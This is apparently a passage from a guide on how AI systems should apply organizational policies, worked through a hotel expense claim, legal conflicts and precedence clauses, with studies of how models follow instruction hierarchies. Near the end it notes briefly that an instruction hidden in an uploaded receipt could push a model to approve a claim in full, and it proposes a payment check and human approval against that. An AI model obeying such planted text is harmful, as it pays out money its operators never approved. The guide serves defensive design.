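Universities often hold students to the catalogue, the official list of degree requirements, for the year they entered. A student who enrolled in 2023, when her degree required 120 credits, can still graduate with 120 even if the 2025 catalogue raises the total to 126. This protects several years of planning, but advisers have to work with four or five catalogues at once. If the university lets students switch to a newer catalogue, it should require them to adopt all of that catalogue's degree requirements so that they can't combine the easiest parts of each. Rules on exam conduct can still change for everyone on the same day.

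### A model transition clause

The finance director could have prevented most of the uncertainty by adding a transition clause to version 4:

| Part | Wording | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Reference date | "This version applies to hotel nights from 1 March 2026. Version 3 applies to earlier nights, whenever the employee claims." | Different limits for the same night because of paperwork |
| Continuity | "Version 3 stays in force until this version starts, even if we postpone the start." | Days with no limit at all |
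| Existing bookings | "Employees who booked before we announced this version, and cannot cancel free of charge, may use version 3's limit if it is higher." | A cut to money that employees have already committed |
| Procedure | "All claims filed from 1 March use the new form. Deadlines for earlier trips do not become shorter." | Two forms in use at once, and claims that expire overnight |
| Discipline | "For earlier breaches, the milder penalty applies." | Penalties that employees could not have known about |
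| Paid claims | "We reopen paid claims only to correct errors." | Recalculating every old claim after each change |

The continuity part follows section 17 of the *Interpretation Act 1978*, under which an old enactment remains in force until its replacement starts.

The first part refers to nights rather than trips because a stay can span the change. If someone pays €210 a night on 27 February, 28 February and 1 March, the company pays 2 × €150 + €180 = €480.

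### Which version governs the hotel claim

Under that clause, the salesperson would receive €540. Even without it, the stay date is the stronger reading, because the policy limits the price of a hotel night and all three nights were in March, after version 3 had ended. The booking was an existing arrangement, and the stay was one of its future effects. This reading also doesn't harm the salesperson, because the limit went up. The company pays €90 more than under version 3, but it can't reasonably claim that the change surprised it, because it wrote version 4 and chose the starting date.

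The argument for using the booking date is that she chose a €210 room when the limit was €150, and a colleague who respected that limit may have stayed somewhere worse. If the room was non-refundable, the company could add that the expense arose in February. These arguments have some force, but accepting them would mean applying the €150 limit to nights after it had ended.

The answer might reverse if version 4 had lowered the cap, say from €180 to €150. Using the booking date would then give €540, and using the stay date €450. If the salesperson booked a non-refundable room in reliance on the €180 limit, applying version 4 would cost her another €90 for a decision she could no longer change. That resembles the new burdens on past transactions in *Landgraf*, so the booking date becomes the stronger choice. Her case would be weaker if the company had announced the cut before 20 February, or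 if she could have cancelled for free after hearing about it.

One rule can produce both results: the date of the stay determines which limit applies, but a new limit doesn't reduce the amount for a commitment that an employee made in good faith and can't undo. This rule is narrower than always choosing the version that pays more, because it doesn't protect an employee who rushes to book after hearing that the limit will fall.

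### How language models choose

Language models tend to choose the newer rule. Huang and colleagues gave nine models the facts of Chinese civil cases decided between 2022 and 2024 and asked which provisions applied. A provision counted as correct only if the model also named the correct version. All nine scored above 70% when the Civil Code governed and below 25% when an earlier law did. In additional tests on the cases under earlier law, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 28% to 32% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12% to 41%, depending on the reasoning setting.

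The original nine models mostly did well on questions about the law itself, scoring at least 88% when asked which statute a provision came from and above 80% on abstract questions about when each law applies. A short reminder to consider the timing of events and retroactivity raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the older cases from 14% to 47%, and GPT-5.4's from 24% to 42%. Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 1% to 11%. The researchers tested the reminder only on cases under earlier law, so a company that adopts it should check that its AI doesn't start applying old rules where current ones apply.

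In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) used software to extract the date from a German legal question and search only the provisions in force on that date. In one example, an auditor's negligence in March 2020 cost a company €1.2 million. The law at the time capped such claims at €1 million, but the current cap is €1.5 million, so a model using today's law would wrongly award the full amount. On questions about a single older provision, Claude Opus 4.5 gave a fully correct outcome 35% of the time on its own, 64% with web search, and 79% or 81% with the date filter, depending on the filter's version.

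That software needs one date, and the hotel claim has several, so the company has to choose the reference date before the search runs.

### What the AI needs in its records

Besides each clause's effective dates, the register needs a field for the event those dates refer to, such as "hotel night" or "booking". It should also hold the transition clause and the date the company told employees about the change.

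Each claim needs the cancellation terms and separate dates for the booking, every hotel night, the filing, the decision and the payment. The AI should take the booking date from the hotel's confirmation if possible, because the date on the receipt may be the checkout date.

If the new policy has no transition clause, the AI can proceed as follows:

1. **Look for an existing answer.** The company may have a general rule for policy changes, or the finance director may have ruled on a similar claim.
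2. **Calculate the payout under each plausible date.** If the room had cost €140 a night, both versions would pay €420, and the AI could approve the claim without choosing. The European Commission made a similar check in a 2010 decision on Danish state aid. It applied the new regulation because the old one was no longer in force, but added that the old one would have led to the same conclusion, as European Law Blog's *Case C-303/13 P European Commission v Jørgen Andersen* (2015) reports.
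3. **Pay the amount that both versions support.** Here that is €450.
4. **Ask the policy owner about the difference.** The AI can recommend paying the other €90 and give the reasons for using the stay date.

The finance director's ruling should cover every trip booked before 1 March and taken afterwards. The policy office should add the ruling to the register, so that the next traveller's payment doesn't depend on who reviews the claim.

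## Check internal policy against the law

The finance director can decide which version of the expense policy covers a hotel stay, but she can't change what the law entitles an employee to. A court may refuse to enforce a clause even if the right person signed it and it is properly recorded in the register. Before an AI system applies a rule, it has to check whether it is possible to follow both the rule and the law.

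### Four relations between policy and law

Often the policy is simply stricter than the law. If the law lets employees accept gifts worth up to €100 and the company's limit is €50, an employee who stays under €50 obeys both. The OECD (2023) publishes voluntary guidelines for multinational companies that go beyond the law in many cases. Under these guidelines, for example, companies should not punish workers who report a breach of company policy in good faith. Where the law covers only reports of illegal conduct, a company that adopts this rule protects more people without breaking the law.

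A policy can also permit what the law forbids. A clause in the arbitration agreement between the US cable company Charter and its employees let Charter recover lawyers' fees from an employee without showing that her claim was frivolous or groundless. California's employment discrimination law doesn't allow that, as Justice Corrigan explained in *Ramirez v. Charter Communications, Inc* (2024). An AI that billed former employees under that clause would be demanding money they don't owe.

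Other policies forbid what the law protects or withhold what it requires. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen made a tax manager promise not to do the same work for the same clients for 18 months after leaving. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the California Supreme Court held the promise invalid because state law protects people's freedom to practise their profession. IBM told thousands of employees to work from home in March 2020 and never reimbursed them for internet access, phones or equipment. In *Thai v. International Business Machines Corp* (2023), the California Court of Appeal let a case over these expenses proceed after a lower court had dismissed it, but made no final finding against IBM.

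Finally, two countries' laws can conflict, as when a US court orders a company to hand over files that European data protection law restricts it from sending.

### A hotel cap in California

Suppose a colleague who lives and works in California, for the company's private subsidiary there, joined the client visit in March and has the same hotel bill, three nights at €210. Under version 4, she gets €540. If the Sales Travel Procedure prevails over version 4, she gets the full €630 and there is no legal question to resolve. If it doesn't, the AI has to consider two provisions.

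The California Labor Code's *Section 2802* (2023) requires employers to reimburse "all necessary expenditures or losses" that employees incur as a direct result of their duties. These include all reasonable costs. Awards carry interest from the date of the expense, and employees can recover the lawyers' fees they spent to enforce this right. *Section 2804* (2025) of the same code makes any agreement to waive these benefits "null and void", so the colleague keeps her claim even though she signed a policy with a €180 limit.

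Neither section mentions hotels, and the leading case, the California Supreme Court's *Gattuso v. Harte-Hanks Shoppers, Inc.* (2007), is about driving expenses. A publisher of advertising booklets required its outside sales staff to drive their own cars and argued that their higher pay covered the cost. The court accepted that an employer can reimburse employees with a fixed sum or through their wages, but the employer must identify which part of the pay is reimbursement, and that part must cover everything the employee necessarily spent. If it falls short, the employer must make up the difference, even if the employee agreed to the amount.

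The reasoning extends easily to hotels. According to a 2000 legislative analysis that the court quoted, employers must reimburse the cost of travel they require on company business. *Do we have to pay employees a per diem when they travel?*, advice from the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), includes lodging among reimbursable expenses and allows "reasonable limits". It also warns that employers can't use filing deadlines to withhold reimbursement, so the company's time limit for claims may be unenforceable in California, as may its cap.

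The cap isn't automatically unlawful, because the employee's choices also have to be reasonable. In *Gattuso*, the court noted that someone who picks an expensive car and replaces it often will run up higher costs than necessary. For the hotel, the result depends on what else was available near the client. If the law covers the reasonable part of a room rate and the policy guarantees up to €180, the company owes 3 × max(€180, *N*), where *N* is the reasonable nightly cost, up to the €210 she paid:

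| Cheapest suitable room | *N* | Company owes |
|---|---|---|
| €170 | €170 | €540 |
| €195 | €195 | €585 |
| €210 | €210 | €630 |

The formula is an inference from *Gattuso*, and no court has adopted it as a rule for hotels. It still shows which facts the AI should collect: room prices on those dates, who chose the hotel, and whether the client or a manager required her to stay there.

California's labour agency presumes that the federal tax authority's mileage rate covers an employee's driving costs, but she can prove that they were higher. A company could treat a €180 hotel cap the same way, as the normal maximum unless the traveller shows that she couldn't reasonably find a suitable room for less.

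The answer also depends on who employs her. During the pandemic, a professor at California State University couldn't get into his office, bought a computer to teach from home and asked the university to pay. CalChamber's *Labor Code’s Requirement to Reimburse Work Expenses Not Applicable to Public Employers* (2025) reports that he lost because the appeal court held in April 2025 that section 2802 doesn't apply to public employers. An AI therefore needs the claim record to show the employing entity as well as the employee's location.

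### What happens to the rest of the policy

One unlawful clause rarely invalidates a whole document. When the tax manager left Andersen, the firm asked him to release it from "any and all" claims. The *Edwards* court read those words as not covering his right to reimbursement, which he couldn't legally waive, so the release remained valid. Courts generally presume that a contract includes applicable law, and they prefer a lawful reading of an ambiguous clause.

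Justice Kennard dissented on this point. The release covered "losses" and "expenses" arising from employment, almost the same words as the statute, so she thought it plainly took the right away. Her objection matters for policy documents because employees don't read them as judges do. An employee who reads "the company never pays more than €180" will probably not claim anything above that amount.

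Adding "except as otherwise prohibited by law" wouldn't help much. The majority called the phrase vague and said it "essentially informs the employee of nothing". It is just as uninformative to an AI, which would still have to find out what the law prohibits. A sentence for California that promises to cover the reasonable cost of a necessary room, even above €180, would help both employees and an AI.

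If no lawful reading is possible, the court has to decide whether to remove the clause and enforce the rest. Corrigan set out the questions for contracts with unfair terms:

1. Is the central purpose of the contract unlawful? If so, the court refuses to enforce any of it.
2. Can the court fix the problem by removing or limiting the clause? If it would have to add new terms, it refuses to enforce the contract.
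3. Would enforcing the rest serve the interests of justice? It would not if the defects suggest a systematic attempt to put the weaker party at a disadvantage.

Each additional invalid clause makes the rest less likely to remain valid, though no fixed number invalidates the whole document. A clause stating that the rest remains valid is evidence of what the parties intended, but it doesn't bind the court.

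These rules are for contracts, so they apply to an internal policy only by analogy. An expense policy has a lawful purpose. In California, the cap would fail only where it blocks payment of a necessary cost, and the rules on receipts and approvals would stand. The AI shouldn't invent a €200 cap for California to fill the gap, since even a court would decline to write a new term, but the finance director can write one.

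### "The stricter standard applies" and "local law prevails"

International companies often deal with legal differences in one sentence of their code of conduct. Two common formulas give different results in the cases above:

| Situation | "The stricter standard applies" | "Local law prevails" |
|---|---|---|
| Gift limit of €50, law allows €100 | Correct: €50 | Unclear: readers may think €100 is now acceptable |
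| Policy allows a fee the law forbids | Correct: no fee | Correct: no fee |
| Policy bans work that the law protects | Wrong: the ban is stricter | Correct: no ban |
| Hotel cap below the necessary cost in California | Unclear: the cap is stricter for the traveller, the law for the employer | Correct, if "local" means where she is employed |
| Two countries' laws require opposite things | No answer: neither is stricter | No answer: both may be local |

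The hotel row is the riskiest for an AI, because a model that takes "stricter" to mean "pays less" will choose €540 and cite the code of conduct, even if the law requires €630.

"Local" is hard to apply when a California employee stays in Paris on a trip that the Irish office arranged. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, point out that an AI must decide separately which court can hear a dispute and which country's law governs it. The answers can differ, and the rules for finding them often leave room for judgement.

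Under the OECD's more careful formula, companies should obey domestic law first, but where it conflicts with the guidelines, they should follow the guidelines as far as they can without breaking the law. A company could write: "Follow both this policy and the law. Where the law requires or protects something that this policy does not allow, follow the law on that point only. Where the law merely permits something, this policy still applies. If the laws of two countries conflict, stop and contact the legal department."

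### When two countries' laws conflict

US courts can order each side in a lawsuit to hand over relevant documents before trial, a process called discovery. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), people injured when a French-built plane crashed in Iowa sued its makers. The makers objected that a French law made it a crime to hand over the documents except through the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty on obtaining evidence abroad. The US Supreme Court held that the treaty was optional and that the French law didn't remove American courts' power to order discovery.

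Judges still have to take the foreign law seriously. The Court listed five considerations: how important the documents are, how specific the request is, whether the information originated in the United States, whether there is another way to get it, and how much each country's important interests would suffer.

The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, added a new source of conflict when it began to apply in 2018. Under Article 48, a foreign court order to transfer personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Article 48 still allows transfers on other grounds, including a narrow one in Article 49 for data needed to establish, exercise or defend legal claims.

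American judges still apply the *Aérospatiale* considerations. In *Finjan v. Zscaler* (2019), a federal court in California ordered a security company to produce a British employee's emails despite the company's GDPR objections. A protective order limited who could see them. Lawyers in such cases try to reduce the conflict by narrowing the request, removing names or using the treaty procedure. If that fails, the company may have to choose between penalties from the US court and a GDPR fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

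Editing documents won't resolve every conflict, for instance when a government orders a company to help suppress a trade union. The UN's advice, reproduced in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 23*, is that companies should obey all applicable laws, look for ways to honour human rights principles when requirements conflict, and treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as a matter of legal compliance. The OECD also encourages the governments concerned to cooperate to resolve the problem, which may take longer than a court's deadline allows. The British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL) lists further responses: complying in another way, challenging the law in court, delaying, "responsible non-compliance" and leaving the country.

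Executives have to make those choices with legal advice. An AI agent that receives a US demand for German personnel files should keep the files intact and send nothing, because deleting them to protect privacy could be as damaging as sending them. It should also alert the lawyers to the deadline and the countries involved.

### How well AI systems judge legality

*ContextLens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 628 GDPR cases and 600 cases under the EU's AI Act. The models had to decide whether the conduct in each case was permitted, prohibited or outside the law's scope. With a plain prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5 was right in 87.6% of the GDPR cases and 74.8% of the AI Act cases. Always answering "prohibited" would have been right in 76% of the GDPR cases, so GPT-5's score on them is less impressive than it looks.

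The researchers then split each law into separate questions about scope, exceptions, specific provisions and general principles. Models could answer "not sure" or "none of the above", and fixed rules combined the answers. This raised GPT-5's score to 86.3% on the AI Act but lowered it to 81.9% on the GDPR, so a checklist that helps a company with one law may not help with another.

Missing facts were a more basic problem. Three models checked the cases for facts that the law depends on and found some missing in at least 98% of them, usually five or more per case. For example, consent to a chatbot's terms may look valid if the case doesn't mention that the user is a child under 13 in the EU, whose guardian has to consent. Models newer than GPT-5 probably reason better about the law, but they still can't use facts that nobody entered.

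Even the test's answer key is open to dispute. In one case, Microsoft had told users about changes to its privacy policy, and the key labelled this as permitted. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified it as prohibited because informing people isn't the same as getting their consent, and Li and colleagues concede that the model may be right.

An AI's view of the law can also be out of date. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a law firm's guide, calls it a "grey area" whether public employers must reimburse expenses. The ruling against the professor came in 2025. Checking the statute wouldn't have revealed the change, because the California Labor Code's *Section 2802* (2026) still lists no amendment after 2015. The AI also has to check recent court decisions and give the date of the newest source it used.

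### When to refuse and when to ask a lawyer

An AI should refuse an instruction if the current official text of the law plainly forbids the action, the AI has the facts on which the law depends, and no exception plausibly applies. For example, it should refuse to delete emails that a court has ordered the company to preserve, or to send a private company's California employees a form in which they give up reimbursement for necessary costs above the cap.

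Counsel should handle questions that depend on words like "reasonable", on the employer's legal status, on more than one country's law, or on whether the rest of a document remains valid if one part is invalid. Linna and Linna note that judges have to decide a case even when the law is unclear. An AI reviewing expenses can instead leave the question open for counsel.

The professor's case is a good reason to defer to the organization's lawyers. An AI that had read only section 2802 would probably have wrongly concluded that the university was breaking the law. Lawyers may know of an exemption, a settlement or a regulator's ruling that isn't in any searchable document. They are also accountable for their advice. An AI that misreads a statute can repeat the error in thousands of claims before anyone notices.

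But lawyers can be wrong, and their client has an interest in the answer. In *Ramirez*, Corrigan cited an earlier court's concern that employers might write one-sided terms in the hope that nobody would challenge them. An AI that enforces such terms without question makes that strategy easier. The United Nations similarly says that a company can't legitimately be the subject of a human rights complaint and also decide its outcome alone. An employee whose claim the AI rejects should therefore learn where she can contest the decision, including outside the company.

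These arguments support letting the AI decline to take a clearly unlawful step, but not letting it replace the policy with its own view of the law. In doubtful cases, it should follow a written ruling from the legal department. But a lawyer's approval wouldn't justify falsifying a receipt, because no fact the AI might be unaware of could make that lawful.

The AI also has to be careful about whom it warns. Under California Labor Code section 2802, an employer must cover an employee's losses from following an unlawful instruction, unless she believed it was unlawful when she followed it. If an AI tells her that an instruction looks illegal and then helps her carry it out, she may lose that protection. The AI should pause the task and bring in a lawyer before she acts.

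The AI can pay the colleague in California the €540 that version 4 supports and ask counsel about the other €90, including the hotel prices and her employer's name. Until counsel replies, it shouldn't mark the claim as fully paid or ask her to accept the €540 as final. Counsel's ruling should then go in the register beside the hotel clause, with the state, the type of employer and the date someone last checked the law.

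## Apply the order of precedence the organization has declared

If the law leaves the hotel limit to the company, the salesperson's claim still depends on whether version 4's €180 or the Sales Travel Procedure's €220 prevails. Many organizations settle such conflicts in advance with an order-of-precedence clause, which ranks their documents, but version 4 doesn't have one. A one-sentence clause would have decided the claim, and the payout would have differed by €90 depending on which document it ranked higher.

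### How a ranking clause works

US government agencies use a standard clause in negotiated contracts that follow a uniform format. FAR's *52.215-8 Order of Precedence* (1997), part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) that governs federal purchasing, resolves any inconsistency in this order:

1. The Schedule, except the specifications
2. Representations and other instructions
3. Contract clauses
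4. Other documents, exhibits and attachments
5. The specifications

The Schedule includes items, prices and delivery dates, and the specifications describe what the supplier has to make. If the Schedule requires 200 desks by 1 June and the specifications give 1 July, the supplier has to deliver by 1 June.

The wording now depends on which agency is buying. In 2025 the government began to rewrite the FAR, and agencies adopted the new text before it had gone through formal rulemaking. Courtney (2025), in *FAR Class Deviation (Number 26-08) for FAR Part 15*, told procurement staff at the Department of Homeland Security to use the new text from 3 November 2025. Koses (2025), in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 15*, gave the same instruction at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government. The new clause replaces "solicitation" with "request for proposal" but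 keeps the same five ranks.

In March 2026 the codified regulation on the official website still had the 1997 wording. Formal rulemaking began on 23 June 2026 with proposed rules for 20 parts of the FAR, according to *FAR and DFARS Overhaul*, from the law firm Wiley. Until the rulemaking is finished, an AI that searches only the codified regulation will find the right ranking but not the wording GSA uses in new contracts. For contracts already awarded, the contracting officer decides whether to amend the clause. Koses advises staff with questions to try GSA's AI assistant first, after uploading both the new text and the memo that adopts it. The assistant then doesn't have to work out which version applies.

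Two common phrases set precedence for a single provision. In "Notwithstanding section 4, sales staff may spend €220 a night", the sentence overrides section 4. If "subject to" replaces "notwithstanding", section 4 overrides the sentence. A search may return the sentence without section 4, so software should fetch any provision that a retrieved passage refers to in this way. Drafters should avoid "notwithstanding any other provision", since two policies may both contain it.

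### Read the documents together first

A ranking resolves inconsistencies between documents, so someone first has to decide whether the documents are inconsistent. In 2010 the construction firm J N Bentley agreed to do civil engineering work on a hydroelectric plant in Scotland for the energy company RWE. HK Legal's *Order of Precedence Clauses* lists the eight sets of documents that their contract ranked. Part One of the Contract Data came first, the Works Information fifth and the tender last.

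The Contract Data and the Works Information both described the second section of the work, which included the penstock, the pipe that carries water to the turbines. An adjudicator found the descriptions inconsistent and applied the one in the higher-ranked document. He read it as requiring only a short length of pipe on either side of the powerhouse, so Bentley had finished in February 2012. The whole pipeline wasn't complete until October, and the contract set damages for delay.

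Fenwick Elliott's *RWE Npower Renewables Ltd v J N Bentley Ltd* reports that the Court of Appeal held in 2014 that Bentley had to finish the whole pipeline. Both documents referred to completing and testing the pipeline, so the court used the more detailed one to interpret the other. One document required "installing" the generating equipment and the other "testing and commissioning" it, but this difference didn't matter because Bentley was responsible for neither task. The court would need the documents' order of precedence only if there were a "clear and irreconcilable discrepancy" between them.

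Bentley had also argued that the ranking should remove the entire lower-ranked clause. HFW's *Construction Bulletin September 2014* (2014) concludes that precedence applies only to the discrepancy, not to the entire clause or document. So if version 4 prevails on hotel limits, the Sales Travel Procedure's rules on other matters, such as client dinners, remain in force.

Courts are more reluctant to find that documents conflict when the contract has no clause for resolving inconsistencies. Building Law Monthly's *Inconsistent contract terms* describes a 2016 mortgage case in which the Court of Appeal held that, where a contract has such a clause, a court should not assume that inconsistencies are either likely or unlikely.

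An AI can test whether two texts really conflict by trying to write a single rule that respects every word of both. This fails for the hotel claim because version 4 would need an exception for client visits that it doesn't contain. Requiring the AI to write the combined rule down also makes it harder to explain away a real conflict, as the models in CLASH often did.

### Two requirements in the same document

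A ranking of documents can't settle a conflict within a single document. For example, the contractor MT Højgaard designed and installed the foundations of two offshore wind farms in the Solway Firth for the energy group E.ON. Under one provision of E.ON's technical requirements, it had to follow J101, an international design standard. The next provision required the design to "ensure a lifetime of 20 years in every aspect".

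One value in J101 was wrong by a factor of about ten, so the standard greatly overestimated the strength of the grouted joints between the steel parts. Højgaard followed the standard and finished in February 2009, and the joints began to fail in April 2010. The repairs cost €26.25 million.

The contract ranked six groups of documents, but both provisions were in the same paragraph. The Court of Appeal sided with the contractor, calling the 20-year wording "too slender a thread" to support a guarantee. The UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Neuberger (2017), in *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate & Renewables UK Robin Rigg East*, pointed to an introductory paragraph that made E.ON's requirements a minimum and left the contractor to identify where the design had to be more rigorous. So if two requirements in that section differed, the more demanding one prevailed.

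Neuberger would have reached the same result without that paragraph. One design could have satisfied both provisions, since a contractor who assumed weaker joints than J101 did, and designed for them, would still have complied with the instruction to follow J101.

This reasoning works for many internal rules. If one policy requires passwords of at least 12 characters and another requires at least 16, a 16-character password complies with both. But the reasoning doesn't establish that the stricter text always takes precedence, and it can't settle the hotel claim, where no single payment satisfies both texts.

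### Faults in rankings

Some clauses fail because of how the organization drafted them or where it put them. These examples are invented:

| Fault | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A document has no rank | The clause ranks policies and procedures, but the limit is in a regional memo | Add a rank for all other approved documents |
| The ranking is circular | The travel policy prevails over the events policy, the events policy over the purchasing policy, and the purchasing policy over the travel policy | Let one office keep a single list |
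| Titles are unreliable | "Policies prevail over guidelines", but the finance director issued binding mileage rates as a "guideline" | Rank documents by their register codes |
| The clause is in an outranked document | A supplier's tender, ranked last, states that the tender prevails | Put the ranking in the highest document |

The fourth rank in the FAR clause covers unlisted documents. Software can detect a circular ranking by drawing an arrow from each prevailing document to the one it overrides. If the arrows lead back to the starting document, no document ranks highest, and the AI should report the loop instead of following whichever clause it read first.

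Register codes are more reliable than titles, but they also need checking. Courtney's memo is numbered 26-08, while the page headings of its attachment refer to Deviation 25-45.

A department can't raise the rank of its own document by writing that it prevails. If the Sales Travel Procedure contained such a sentence, the AI would need to know who approved it, because the finance director has power over the general travel limits and the head of sales doesn't. The finance director approved this procedure, so she may have intended to grant an exception.

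### Two possible sentences in version 4

Suppose the finance director had added one of these sentences before she signed version 4:

| Sentence | Limit per night | Payout |
|---|---|---|
| "This policy prevails over departmental procedures." | €180 | 3 × min(€210, €180) = €540 |
| "Departments may set other limits." | €220 | 3 × min(€210, €220) = €630 |

Under the first sentence, the two texts still conflict, and version 4 takes precedence. The AI has to confirm from the register that the Sales Travel Procedure is a departmental procedure. Its code, SAL-12, and its owner, the head of sales, both support this.

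The second sentence removes the conflict because version 4 itself allows the sales department to have its own limit. An AI that pays €220 a night for client visits therefore follows both documents.

The second sentence is also riskier to leave so short. "May set" could be read as covering only limits that departments adopt after 1 March 2026, which would exclude the sales limit from 2024. The sentence omits who has to approve a departmental limit and whether there is a maximum. A fuller version could read: "If the finance director has approved a different limit for a department, before or after this policy takes effect, that limit applies to the department's staff."

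Since the issued version 4 contains neither sentence, the AI has to fall back on the traditional maxims for the real claim.

### Rankings written for AI models

AI developers also publish orders of precedence, which determine whose instructions a model should follow. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) assigns each instruction a level:

| Level | Where the instruction comes from | What can override it |
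|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI, in the Model Spec or a system message | Root |
| Developer | The company building on the model, or Model Spec defaults | Root and system |
| User | The person using the product, or Model Spec defaults | Any level above; users can also override the defaults |
| Guideline | Model Spec defaults | Any level above, even by implication |
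| No authority | Tool results, quoted text and the model's own messages | Not applicable |

The document also has a "subject to" clause, which delegates all remaining power to the system, the developer and the user but gives root-level instructions precedence.

Under OpenAI's rules, a model should default to inaction when two root principles conflict. Within any other level, an instruction in a later message overrides an earlier one that contradicts it. OpenAI revises these rules, and UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions* links to an edition dated 18 December 2025. According to the October edition, OpenAI's production models do not yet fully reflect it.

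Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should lean towards the more cautious instruction when an operator, the company that deploys the model, gives it two conflicting instructions and one is more permissive than the other. If the instructions are ambiguous, Claude should look for the best overall interpretation. It should generally raise the problem with the user only if the operator seems to have meant users to see the instructions.

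Suppose a company's first message instructs the model to approve claims of up to €200 without review, and a later message sets the limit at €500 without mentioning the earlier one. OpenAI's tie-break rule favours €500, while Anthropic's favours €200. Switching suppliers could therefore change the company's approval limit even if its instructions stayed the same.

Neither tie-break is a rule about company policy. The later message may contain the older policy, for instance if the software loads version 4 before version 3. "Cautious" is also unclear for a payment, because a lower amount protects the company's money but may leave an employee short.

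Retrieved documents often reach the model as tool results, which have no authority in OpenAI's scheme unless a higher-level instruction grants it. A developer should therefore state in the standing instructions that clauses from the policy register are binding and that other retrieved text is only information. The instructions should also tell the model to report conflicts to the employee or the finance office rather than resolve them silently.

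### Do models follow a declared order?

A published ranking describes how a model should behave. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) measures how models do behave, using 1,080 scenarios in which no reply could follow every instruction. In one, each of five sources had a different instruction for naming data fields. In others, the instructions conflicted over which tool to call, where to write a file, how to order three steps, or whether to refuse an action.

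The instructions came from an operator, a configuration file, a user, a tool result and a saved note. The researchers kept the wording of each instruction fixed and changed only its position, the role of the message that carried it, and the label above it. They ran 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families. They tested the Qwen models with and without reasoning before the answer, and the gpt-oss models only with it because they always reason, for a total of 26 configurations. Software scored almost 1.9 million replies.

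In one experiment, each instruction had a priority number from 1 to 6, and the prompt included the rule that the lower number wins. Among replies that followed one of the instructions, the share that followed the one with the lower number ranged from 50.8% to 98.5%.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 50.8% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.3% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 75.7% | 95.4% |
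| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9% | 98.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Not tested | 94.3% |

These percentages leave out replies that followed none of the instructions. When Laddha and colleagues counted those as failures, the best score fell from 98.5% to 87.1%. No configuration reliably kept even two priority levels in order in 95% of usable replies. In an expense system, the excluded failures are less dangerous, because a claim without a decision is easier to notice than a claim paid under the wrong rule.

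Reasoning helped most of the Qwen models follow explicit priority numbers, with gains of up to about 26 percentage points. The effect was less consistent when the operator's higher rank was implied only by its place in the system message, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. With reasoning, four of five Qwen 3 sizes followed the operator's instruction more often, but five of seven Qwen 3.5 sizes followed it less often.

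Position often mattered more than source. The model followed the first of two conflicting lines between 72% and 95% of the time when both were in the same message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. A developer who moves a policy clause into its own message could therefore reverse the model's choice without changing any text.

Putting a policy in the system message gave it little protection. When an operator's instruction there conflicted with a later instruction, Qwen 3 models followed the operator's 6% to 17% of the time, and Qwen 3.5 models 12% to 42%. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI had trained to rank system and developer messages above user messages, followed it 63% and 76% of the time. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, all 26 configurations followed the operator's instruction less often when it was in the system message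 than when the same labelled text came first in a user message. The reason is uncertain because the system message also contained the tool descriptions, and the effect didn't appear in formatting tasks, which had no task tools.

When two instructions conflicted and the models followed one of them, they flagged the conflict or hedged in at most 2.9% of replies, judging by keywords. An employee reading one of the other replies wouldn't learn that another rule existed.

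Most of the instructions were single synthetic lines, and the experiment didn't include the leading commercial models, which may do better. A real policy clause also has cues, such as its subject and date, that a line about field names lacks. But a company can't assume that these differences help. When the researchers also embedded 50 of the scenarios in realistic text, gpt-oss followed the operator's instruction 15 to 30 points less often, and the results for Qwen were mixed.

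### Keep the ranking outside the prompt

If a prompt ends with "the Global Expense Policy prevails over departmental procedures", the model has to detect the conflict, recall the ranking and apply it every time. Ordinary software can look up the ranking and apply it without error if the ranking is in the register. Each document's entry needs a field for the documents it prevails over and the subjects on which it does so.

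With the first of the two sentences in version 4, the search for the hotel claim would return both hotel clauses. The software would find that FIN-07 prevails over SAL-12 on hotel limits and give the model the €180 clause, with a note that the €220 limit doesn't apply. The model could then explain the €540 to the salesperson, who may have read the Sales Travel Procedure before she booked.

Deciding whether two clauses conflict takes more judgement, as the pipeline case shows, so the software should apply the ranking only to conflicts that the policy owners have confirmed.

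Some companies will still put the ranking in a prompt, perhaps because they have only a few documents. They should use a model that reasons before answering, write the rank beside each clause, and run the same claims with the clauses in both orders. If the payout changes with the order, the model isn't following the ranking. Moving the policy to the end of the prompt raised its success rate on Qwen 3 and gpt-oss, but the same position would also help an instruction hidden in an uploaded receipt to approve the claim in full. The payment software should therefore also check the amount against the prevailing limit and require a person's approval to release more than €540.

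## Apply the higher, later and more specific rules

When no clause ranks two conflicting documents, lawyers fall back on three traditional maxims, each with its own justification:

1. The higher rule prevails (*lex superior*) because its author has more authority. If the board bans gifts to officials, the head of sales can't allow them, since her power to issue procedures comes from the board.
2. The later rule prevails (*lex posterior*) because people change their minds. If the finance director signs a meal cap of €50 in 2024 and one of €60 in 2026, the second is better evidence of what she wants now.
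3. The more specific rule prevails (*lex specialis*) because its author paid closer attention to the case. Someone who sets a hotel limit for trade fairs has probably looked at trade-fair prices, and the author of a general limit may not have.

These maxims are conventions, because we can use logic to show that two rules conflict but not to decide which one should win. Zorzetto points out in *The Lex Specialis Principle and its Uses in Legal Argumentation* (2012) that a legal system can equally well prefer the general rule. Italy's Civil Code does this for property registers by preserving special statutes only if they are consistent with its own rules.

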